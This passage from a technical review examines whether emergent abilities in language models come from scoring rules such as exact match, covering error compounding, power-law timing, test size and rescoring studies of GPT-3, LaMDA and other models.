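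The slower decline comes from assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, not just from concentrating the errors on a few tokens. A 1 per cent error rate spread over 100 tokens leaves 37 per cent of texts perfect, and putting the same number of errors on nine key tokens leaves 35 per cent. If a text of 1,000 tokens had only 18 key tokens, about 12 per cent of such texts would be perfect, compared with 0.004 per cent under the uniform rate. Arbuzov and colleagues have not measured how the number of key tokens grows, and they describe their work as a synthesis of other people's results. They also treat a swapped synonym as harmless, while exact match counts it as a failure.

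### Whether one error makes the next likelier

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, the chance of a run without mistakes would not fall to one half until about turn 69.

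The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns did not cause the fall. They then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy over a long error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

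Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could still keep a counter that increased by 1 each time under conditions where they had failed to keep a running total.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) suggests that confidence does not always protect a model from the effects of earlier wrong answers in a conversation. It compares how often models solved each problem with and without those answers. For GPT-4.1 on spatial reasoning, the two success rates had a rank correlation of only 0.13 after two wrong answers, so success on a problem without earlier errors was a poor predictor of success with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

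These experiments concern whole answers in a conversation, and the effect may be different between the tokens of one sentence. If it does occur there, later errors lower per-token accuracy but don't change exact match, because, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out, a single wrong token already fails the whole sentence. Suppose each of ten tokens has a 0.9 chance of being correct when all earlier tokens are correct, and every token after the first error is wrong. Exact match is still 0.35, but per-token accuracy falls to 0.59. Putting 0.59 into the shortcut would give a predicted exact match of 0.005.

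Exact-match accuracy can also fall faster with length than the shortcut predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models repetitive tasks, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short outputs and then dropped more steeply than it would if errors were independent. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 positions.

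Splitting a task into parts would not help if errors were independent, because p^(L/2) × p^(L/2) is still p^L. Hou and colleagues found that splitting did help Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply long strings of quantum operators. The length at which the model got half its answers right rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three.

They interpret the steep drop as earlier steps affecting later ones, but leave the mechanism open. Errors in the written answer can't cause the drop, because a single error already makes the whole answer wrong. Accuracy at each step must therefore fall even when all the earlier steps are correct, either late in the output or throughout a longer task. Errors in a model's hidden reasoning could contribute.

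Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer one explanation. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to its context add up, and that an error occurs when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × length²))

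With r = 0.001, accuracy is almost 1 at length 10, 0.67 at length 30 and 0.10 at length 100. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 30 were also 0.67, it would be 0.88 at length 10 and 0.26 at length 100. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks and three models with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

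### Why loss does not give greedy accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues get their p from the cross-entropy loss, as exp(−loss). For a single sentence, exp(−average loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. Raised to the power L, it is exactly the probability of producing the target by sampling. Greedy decoding works differently, because it only matters whether the correct token is the most probable one. The table shows two ten-token sentences:

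| Probabilities of the correct tokens | exp(−average loss) | Exact match when sampling | Greedy per-token accuracy | Greedy exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.4, each the most probable | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine at 0.99, the last at 0.45 behind a rival at 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0 |

The second sentence has much the better loss, but greedy decoding gets it wrong every time.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for models that copy strings of bits. As one of these models becomes more confident on some input, there must be other inputs that it copies wrongly under greedy decoding, and these errors have no visible effect on perplexity, which is exp(average loss).

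Average loss can also get worse while accuracy hardly changes. In an experiment in *When Mean CE Fails* (2026), mean loss on the correct answers rose during training, while greedy accuracy stayed within a range of about four percentage points. Loss was about 2.6 times as high on questions the model got wrong as on those it got right, so it still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it rose in both groups. One cause was the format of some questions. When filling in a blank, the model gave a high probability to punctuation such as a question mark and very little to the answer, although it answered correctly when a question about the same fact was worded differently.

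## How the score shifts the apparent date of learning

A claim that a model learned a task at step 10,000 can refer to four different points on a learning curve:

- the onset, where the score is first measurably above its baseline
- the half-rise point, where the score is halfway between its baseline and its final value
- the steepest point, where the score is rising fastest
- a kink, where the trend changes, as when a flat curve starts to climb

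Switching from partial credit to exact match can move the onset, the half-rise point and the steepest point by a factor of ten or more for the same model. A kink stays at the same step but can become too small to see.

### The token accuracy that exact match requires

If every token has the same conditional accuracy p, exact match is p^L and reaches 0.5 when p = 2^(−1/L). If the conditional accuracies differ, the same holds for their geometric mean. The table gives the token accuracy needed for three exact-match scores:

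| Tokens in the target | Exact match 0.01 | Exact match 0.5 | Exact match 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.986 | 0.998 |

For 50-token sentences, almost all of the visible rise in exact match happens while token accuracy goes from 0.91 to 0.998. Someone reading the token-accuracy curve would probably say that the model had already learned the task at 0.91.

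How much later exact match rises depends on how quickly the model's token accuracy goes from, say, 0.5 to 0.93, so these figures alone don't determine it.

### Timing when the loss follows a power law

To turn accuracies into dates, Schaeffer and colleagues assume, only as an illustration, that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters. The same calculation works for training steps. The results below come from this formula, not from measurements of real models.

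Let the loss per token at step t be (t/T)^(−a). T is the step at which the loss equals 1, and the exponent a determines how fast it falls. With a = 1, doubling the number of steps halves the loss. With a = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many steps. Token accuracy is exp(−loss), so for a target of L tokens:

exact match = exp(−L(t/T)^(−a))

This is the exact-match score under sampling, not greedy decoding. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for t gives:

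half-rise point = T(L/ln 2)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the dates are as follows, in multiples of T:

| Point on the curve | Token accuracy | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Steepest point, linear axis | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Steepest point, logarithmic axis | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Half-rise point | 1.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 72 |
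| Score reaches 0.9 | 9.5 | 47 | 95 | 475 |

All the columns describe the same model. For ten-token sentences, the half-rise point is 1.4T by token accuracy and 14.4T by exact match. The ratio between the two dates is L^(1/a), so it depends on how fast the loss falls as well as on sentence length. For ten tokens, the ratio would be 100 with a = 0.5 and about 3 with a = 2.

The steepest point depends on whether the graph's axis is linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis, exact match for ten tokens rises fastest at 5T, when the score is 0.14. On a logarithmic axis, it rises fastest at 10T, when the score is 0.37. Two people could therefore use the same data and give dates for the "jump" that differ by a factor of two. The half-rise point is the same on both axes.

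The half-rise point also exists when the score levels off below 0.5, unlike the step at which the score reaches 0.5. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so some loss may always remain. If that loss is 0.05 per token, exact match under sampling levels off at exp(−0.05L), which is 0.61 for 10 tokens and 0.08 for 50. The 50-token score never reaches 0.5, but it still reaches half its final value at 72T, as before.

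Partial credit and exact match also give different dates for learning in real data. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compares scores across models of increasing compute on the BIG-Bench task of unscrambling the letters of a word. Exact match rose suddenly, while token edit distance improved steadily at first and then stayed flat. Most of the learning therefore appears to happen in the smaller models when measured by edit distance, and in the larger ones when measured by exact match.

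The flat average edit distance doesn't fit the simple formula, though. If token errors were independent, the expected number of errors in a ten-token answer would fall from 2.1 to 0.1 as exact match rose from 0.1 to 0.9. When average edit distance stays flat while more answers become perfect, the errors are becoming concentrated in fewer answers, so the answers that are still wrong must be getting worse on average.

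### Longer targets delay the rise without making it steeper

Under the power-law formula, exact match is 0.1 when the total loss over the sentence is 2.30, and 0.9 when it is 0.105. Raising exact match from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore takes a 22-fold reduction in loss, whatever the length of the sentence. That reduction takes 22^(1/a) times as many steps, or about 10^(1.34/a) times as many.

When training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, the curves for 5, 10 and 50 tokens therefore have the same shape, and a longer target only moves the curve to the right. On a linear axis, a longer target also stretches the curve. With a = 1, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 91T steps for 10 tokens and about 450T for 50.

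This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' statement that their formula produces a sharp ability on longer sequences when the axis is logarithmic, because how sudden a rise looks depends on the range of model sizes on the graph. The curve for a short target may already be well above zero at the smallest model shown, so it looks like ordinary improvement. The curve for a long target rises at larger model sizes, so the graph includes its long flat section and the rise looks more sudden. Extending the graph to smaller models would show a flat section for the short target too.

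The result also depends on the power law. Length can make a rise look sharper, but only if the loss falls faster than a power law. Suppose the loss per token falls exponentially, as exp(−t/T). Exact match then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 3.1T steps at any length, so on a linear axis length moves the curve without changing its shape. On a logarithmic axis, longer targets give steeper curves. The same rise takes a fivefold increase in steps for 5 tokens, a threefold increase for 10 and a twofold increase for 50.

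### How sharp a rise the formula allows

Exact match jumps only if the exponent is large. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that overall test loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, when the other factors aren't limiting the model. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) gives the exponent for parameters as about 0.076 for language models, compared with about 0.5 for image classification. Raising exact match from 0.1 to 0.9 would take 2.7 orders of magnitude more parameters with an exponent of 0.5, and 17.6 with an exponent of 0.076, which is a wider range than any series of models could cover.

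The two largest GPT-3 models have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 13.5-fold difference. If the loss on a task fell with an exponent of 0.076, exact match could rise by at most 7 points between them, from 0.33 to 0.40, whatever the target length. With an exponent of 1, it could rise from 0.06 to 0.81. A smooth improvement can therefore produce a jump in exact match only if the loss on the task falls much faster than overall loss usually does.

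In slides on the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, a Stanford reading group (2026) plots the formula and describes the plot as "very discontinuous". The plot uses an exponent of 10, about 130 times the one for overall loss, so a 36 per cent increase in parameters raises exact match from 0.1 to 0.9. The group also multiplies the loss by 10,000, but this only moves the curve to the right, as a longer target would.

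Loss on a single task can fall much faster than overall loss. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models of increasing size, with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They estimated how often each model's programs passed all the tests for a coding problem. On one easy problem, the success rate rose from 0.004 with 36 million parameters to 0.80 with 1.5 billion. Fitting the formula to their six published values gives an exponent of about 0.8, roughly ten times the one for overall loss. With that exponent, raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a bit less than a fiftyfold increase in size. This is only one problem, though, and the training data grew along with the models.

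The general form of the formula also fits many benchmarks when training compute replaces steps. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses the equation −log(accuracy) = A/C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, the equation predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks. On the three that use exact match, the average errors were 1.7 points for WebQS, 2.6 for TriviaQA and 5.6 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

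Several of the 12 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to prefer one option over the others. The same equation fits these tests too, after subtracting the share of answers a model would get right by guessing, so the good fit is not evidence that benchmark scores rise because many tokens have to be right at once. Krajewski and colleagues do not explain why the equation works.

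### Tokens that improve at different speeds

The formula assumes that every token's loss falls with the same exponent. If one token's loss falls more slowly, the score starts to rise at nearly the same time but finishes much later. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token sentence have an exponent of 1 and the tenth has an exponent of 0.25. Exact match reaches 0.1 at about 5.5T, compared with 4.3T if all ten tokens had an exponent of 1. The half-rise point moves from 14T to 33T, and the point where the score reaches 0.9 moves from 95T to about 8,400T.

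Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They plot log(−log(score)) against the logarithm of model size, which turns the formula into a straight line. If the tokens, or the steps of a longer piece of reasoning, have different exponents, the line bends and progress slows. This happens because the slope at any point is an average of the exponents, weighted by each token's share of the remaining loss. Tokens whose loss falls quickly soon have little left, so the slope comes to depend mostly on the slower ones.

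This proof shows that when each step follows a power law, having many steps makes progress slower than the formula predicts, even though many steps are a common explanation for sudden learning. Some tasks still improve faster than it predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must copy an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as "!10!22!2015!". On five of them, progress sped up as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, which left too few data points to judge whether progress sped up.

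Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a slow-starting mechanism with a larger exponent eventually overtakes the others. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the data better, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, so it would fit better even if the explanation were wrong. Each task had only 20 questions. If some were harder than others, averaging over them could also make part of the curve accelerate, although they expected little variation in difficulty.

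### Kinks that exact match hides

The loss falls smoothly in all the examples so far, so none of the curves has a kink. Now suppose that token accuracy on ten-token sentences jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 at step 1,000, perhaps because the model has learned the grammar, and then climbs slowly to 0.95 by step 20,000. Exact match also jumps at step 1,000, but only from 0.0000001 to 0.001, which is too small to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. The visible rise comes later, during the slow climb, when exact match goes from 0.001 to 0.60.

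For an answer of L tokens with token accuracy p, a small change in token accuracy is multiplied by L × p^(L−1) in the exact-match score. For ten tokens, this multiplier is 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 6.3 at p = 0.95. It passes 1 at p = 0.77, so exact match shrinks changes below that accuracy and magnifies changes above it. For 50 tokens, the crossover is at 0.92. An exact-match curve is therefore a poor guide to changes early in learning, even sudden ones.

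A smooth change in p gives a smooth change in p^L, so the formula p^L can't create a kink, but a threshold can. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, while the benchmark reports only whether it has passed a certain value. The reported result therefore jumps from 0 to 1. Greedy decoding works this way on a single sentence, but a whole test set shows a sharp jump only if many sentences cross their thresholds at about the same time.

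Researchers can check whether a kink comes from a threshold by looking at a continuous score at the same checkpoints. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) does this for BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. During training, some of BERT's attention came to follow the grammatical links between words, and its performance on a grammar test improved abruptly. The original measure of attention counted a link as right if the correct word received the most attention. The transition remained when this measure was replaced with the amount of attention on the correct word, and when accuracy on the grammar test was replaced with the relative probability of the correct answer, so thresholds in the scores can't explain it.

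These continuous scores deal with one choice at a time. For whole sequences, Zhao and colleagues propose taking the highest loss on any token in each answer, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, and averaging it over the test set. Like exact match, this measure is sensitive to a single bad token, but it can still show progress when almost no answers are perfect. If the worst token in an L-token answer has a loss of m, the probability of sampling the whole answer is between exp(−Lm) and exp(−m). The measure's curve can have small kinks where one token replaces another as the worst, but it can't jump unless the loss on some token does.

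### Scores too small for the test to register

On a test of N items, the smallest non-zero exact-match score is 1/N. Suppose a model has a token accuracy of 0.6 on ten-token sentences, with independent errors. Its true exact-match rate is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. The chance that it scores zero on a 100-item test is (1 − 0.006)^100, or about 55 per cent. With 1,000 items, the chance is only 0.2 per cent.

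The number of items a test needs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is about 3 divided by the true score. That is about 500 items at a token accuracy of 0.6, 3,000 at 0.5 and 29 million at 0.2. In the earlier example, where token accuracy jumped from 0.2 to 0.5, an ordinary exact-match test would have too few items to detect success at 0.2, and a 100-item test would usually show a score of zero at both accuracies.

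A model can score zero on exact match even when its token accuracy is high. If it gets none of 100 sentences right, its true exact-match rate could still be as high as about 0.03, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. By the same calculation, that rate corresponds to a token accuracy of 0.70 for ten-token sentences and 0.93 for 50-token sentences.

The onset of exact match therefore depends partly on the size of the test. If the onset is the step at which a test of N items should produce one success on average, the power-law formula puts it at T(L/ln N)^(1/a). For ten-token sentences and a = 1, that is 4.3T with 10 items, 2.2T with 100 and 1.1T with 10,000. The half-rise point does not depend on N. Test size affects the onset of per-token accuracy less, because 100 ten-token sentences contain 1,000 tokens to score.

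Researchers can get a finer measurement by writing more test items, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for GPT-3's arithmetic, or by sampling many answers to each item. Hu and colleagues' sampling method, PassUntil, draws answers to a question until a set number are right, then divides that number by the total drawn. With up to 100,000 draws per question, they found success rates of around 0.00001 in small models that score zero on ordinary tests, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

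In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a model has to name a film described in emojis, which researchers had cited as an example of sudden learning. The largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, had a success rate of 0.0026, and Hu and colleagues had predicted 0.0024 from the smaller models. With one sampled answer to each of the 41 questions, the largest model would score zero on the whole test about nine times in ten.

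PassUntil overestimates the low success rates it is meant to measure when sampling stops after only a few successes. To save computation, Hu and colleagues stop after r = 1 or 2 successes and estimate the rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples drawn. If the true rate is 0.001, the estimate averages about 0.007 with r = 1 and about twice the true rate with r = 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias, but requires at least two successes.

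Repeated sampling also doesn't help with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time, so only more test items can make a greedy exact-match score finer. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves, they left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance because those results were too noisy. Their equation predicts the later part of the rise well, but without those runs it gives little information about the onset.

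## Rescoring language models of different sizes

The power-law formula shows how exact match can make steady improvement look like a late rise, but it can't show whether this happened with GPT-3 or LaMDA. To find out, researchers have scored the same models in several ways and compared the curves.

### Loss and partial credit on BIG-Bench tasks

Wei and colleagues made such a comparison in an appendix to their 2022 paper, using six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's headline score jumped. The model writes an answer in three of them and chooses from a list of options in the other three. Models trained with up to about 10^22 operations scored close to chance on all six. But when Wei and colleagues plotted the same models' loss on the correct answers, it fell on every task, so the small models were improving by this measure even over the range of sizes where the headline score did not move.

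The headline scores therefore hid some improvement. But on the three writing tasks, the loss also starts to fall faster (an "elbow" in the curve) at the model size where the headline score starts to rise sharply. Loss has no threshold and doesn't require every token to be right, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have produced the elbow.

Google's training choices may have contributed to the upward bend in the curve after 29 billion parameters. LaMDA's versions with 8.6 billion and 29 billion parameters both trained on about 132 billion tokens, while the 69-billion version trained on 292 billion and the 137-billion version on 674 billion. Adding parameters alone usually helps less than adding parameters and data together, so the curve could bend there without any special change in what the models learned.

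On the three multiple-choice tasks, the falling loss is weak evidence of progress. Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.99 to one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.3 on the correct option. A model that gives each option 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, although it is no better at identifying the answer. In LaMDA, the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at the size where accuracy rose.

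In the appendix, Wei and colleagues also tested partial credit directly by scoring three writing tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how close an output is to a reference. Performance jumped on every metric, which is one reason they did not consider exact match a complete explanation.

They left out two tasks, one of which was recovering a word from its scrambled letters. They argued that word-level partial credit is not valid for these tasks because they test how well a model manipulates the words in its input. This is clearly right for a one-word answer, since a word-level score is all-or-nothing. Edit distance on smaller pieces of the word does give partial credit, and as described earlier, it improves in small models long before exact match does.

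The argument applies only partly to sentences. A model that copies a shuffled sentence unchanged gets every word right, so word overlap alone can't measure unscrambling. But BLEU also counts matching runs of two or more words, which reflect word order.

### Three tests of the scoring explanation

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested predictions from the scoring explanation on the four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI then offered to the public. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump as model size increased, but token edit distance showed steady improvement in the same outputs.

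Adding more test problems allowed exact match to register lower success rates. All four models then scored above chance, and their scores rose steadily with model size on a logarithmic axis. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formula predicts.

Some published GPT-3 results on three-digit addition, which Berti and colleagues quote, show how this can work. The last column treats each answer as three digits with independent errors, so it is the cube root of exact match:

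| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 175 billion | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Exact-match accuracy rises by 0.21 per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 0.64 between the last two, while growth in the implied accuracy per digit slows from 0.64 to 0.44 per tenfold increase. Because the calculation assumes the formula, it shows only that the jump is compatible with steady improvement. Rescoring real outputs, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, is a better test.

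For most other model families they had only published results, so they counted the metrics under which jumps appeared. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in the model, it should appear under every reasonable metric. An automatic measure of suddenness found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Wei's hand-labelled list of jumps included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

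Because LaMDA's outputs were available, Schaeffer and colleagues could also rescore some of the multiple-choice tasks on which its scores had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better).

In their last test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also improved smoothly on single characters, but their performance appeared to jump when they had to get several characters right to score at all.

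The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump. The evidence that one did so in language models has to come from the other two tests. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have real emergent abilities, and that their criticism concerns the earlier claims. Their wording also became more cautious. In a figure caption in the preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities, but in the conference version they wrote that it can explain them.

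### Objections to the rescoring evidence

Four model sizes are too few to establish that a curve is smooth. The fourth GPT-3 model has 26 times as many parameters as the third. Edit distance could have improved suddenly anywhere in that gap, and the plot would look the same. Berti and colleagues add that the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths, and that the claimed match with the formula has no error bounds or statistical tests to support it.

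They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the test with more problems. For some answer lengths, accuracy rises from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between the last two models. They consider this a jump, but it takes up only a sixth of the height of an axis running from one in a million to 1. The logarithmic axis is useful for showing that small models sometimes succeed, as Schaeffer and colleagues predicted, but it obscures how differently small and large models perform.

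Other studies cover many more models but have a different weakness. Berti and colleagues describe one by Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. However, the models came from many developers and differed in architecture and training data. If each family jumped at a different size, the average would still rise gradually. Sun and Wang also fitted smooth curves to the data, which makes a sharp step harder to see.

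The BIG-Bench count depends on the formula for suddenness:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring models)

The emergence score is negative if the model with the lowest result is larger than the model with the highest result. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a jump only when the score exceeded 100. They give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The results span 85 points, in steps of 5, 10 and 70. The median squared step is 100, so the emergence score is 85 divided by the square root of 100, or 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but that range would still exclude their own example.

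The formula also favours metrics on which small models score almost exactly zero. Suppose six models get 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 60 per cent on exact match. Their median step is 0.1 points, so the emergence score is 600. If they instead get 5, 7, 5, 7, 5 and 65 on a partial-credit score, the final jump is also about 60 points, but the median step is 2, so the emergence score is 30. Weak models get some partial credit by luck, so their scores tend to vary more than on exact match. A partial-credit metric could therefore miss the threshold of 100 even when performance jumps just as much.

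The hand-labelled list avoids this problem but has others. If BIG-Bench mostly uses exact match and multiple-choice grade, most jumps will occur under those two metrics whatever the cause. A fair comparison would need the share of all tasks scored with them, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not give. The labels also vary between papers. Wei and colleagues list a task about the periodic table as "smoothly increasing", Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an example of a published emergent ability, and Berti and colleagues cite it as a task that jumps even under partial credit.

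Schaeffer and colleagues point out that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, although the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough that chance alone could produce some sudden-looking curves. Chance is a less likely explanation for tasks on which several model families jump, such as arithmetic.

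### Whether BLEU and ROUGE are smooth scores

Wei and colleagues treat ROUGE as a partial-credit metric, so they take a jump under ROUGE as evidence that exact-match scoring isn't the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues list ROUGE-L-Sum, a ROUGE variant, among the sharp metrics that can create a jump. The two descriptions are compatible because a metric can give credit for a partly correct answer and still exaggerate some improvements.

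If the output is the same length as a single target and none of its wrong tokens occur anywhere in the target, the longest common subsequence consists of exactly the correct tokens. ROUGE-L then equals per-token accuracy, so it doesn't exaggerate the bend in the curve.

When there are several reference answers, ROUGE-L-Sum combines the parts of the output that match any of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this gives an extra advantage to models with few errors, and they report a simulation in which the score falls sharply as the error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.1. A simple calculation suggests that extra references instead help the weaker model much more. If a word matches each of four references independently with probability 0.5, it matches at least one of them with probability 0.94. If the probability for each reference is 0.9, it matches at least one with probability 0.9999. Extra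 references should therefore make the score rise earlier and then flatten. They also can't explain a jump on a task with only one right answer, such as arithmetic.

BLEU is a nonlinear function of token accuracy. If errors are independent and token accuracy is p, a run of n words is correct with probability p^n, so the geometric mean for runs of one to four words is p^2.5. This gives a BLEU of 0.18 at p = 0.5 and 0.77 at p = 0.9, while exact match on ten tokens would be 0.001 and 0.35. BLEU is far less strict than exact match on a ten-token sentence, and unlike exact match it doesn't get stricter as the target grows. On very short answers it can be almost as strict, because an output with no correct four-word run scores zero unless the program applies a correction.

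For BLEU to rise from 0.05 to 0.5 between two neighbouring models, token accuracy has to rise from about 0.30 to 0.76. This large improvement may still have been steady, since neighbouring LaMDA models can differ fivefold in training compute.

*Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's blog post replying to critics, relies most on the transliteration task, in which models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Partial-credit scores on this task jump, and the loss has a large kink at the same model size. Wei concedes that the loss on the arithmetic task is somewhat smoother. Transliteration is also the closest of these tasks to writing a sentence. It provides the strongest evidence in the 2022 data of a change that the scoring rule did not create, though the evidence comes from one model family with uneven training data.

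### Turning points at a given pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested continuous scores on a much denser set of models. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted results against pretraining loss, the average loss on the general text used for training, instead of model size. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch with different amounts of data.

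Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These four are two multiple-choice examinations, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

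Exact match alone can't explain this division. Two of the benchmarks that improved from the start, the question-answering test TriviaQA and a Chinese counterpart, are also scored by exact match, though their answers are usually short, which makes it less severe. GSM8K uses exact match and the examinations use multiple-choice accuracy, yet all four curves turned at about the same loss. If the scoring rules caused these turns, it would be a coincidence that two different rules produced them at the same loss.

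Du and colleagues directly tested the effect of scoring by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the average probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The turning point remained under both. The probability result is particularly useful because hedging can't improve a model's average. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages 0.25, and so does a model that gives every option 0.25.

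The Brier score lacks this property. Summed over the four options, it averages 1.5 for the model that always picks A and 0.75 for the one that gives all four equal probability. A model can therefore halve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score did improve before the turning point, but only in the range above 0.75, where models do worse than they would with equal probabilities.

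Du and colleagues make the same criticism of Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA test. If the published Brier scores are averages over the options, as Du and colleagues suspect, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smaller models' smooth improvement may therefore have come from less extreme probabilities, as in Wei and colleagues' loss results, rather than from partial knowledge of the answers.

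But a Brier score worse than that of equal probabilities doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing. On a two-option test, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 has an average Brier score of 0.39 per option. That is worse than the 0.25 for equal probabilities, even though the model is right more often than chance. Because the score depends on both accuracy and confidence, neither a smooth Brier curve nor a bad Brier score can settle the argument alone.

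Du and colleagues' results have limits. Sampling error could hide small improvements in the flat part of a curve. With about 14,000 questions, MMLU accuracy near 25 per cent is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, and with 1,346 questions C-Eval is uncertain by about 2.3 points. A very slow start followed by faster improvement could therefore look like a turning point. They also did not rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric, so their strongest evidence concerns choosing an answer rather than writing one. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and training text.

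Models with the same loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different text. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Basque. One version trained only on Basque, and the other on a mix that included 20 per cent English. The two reached almost the same loss on new Basque text, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' finding, which applies to models trained on the same text.

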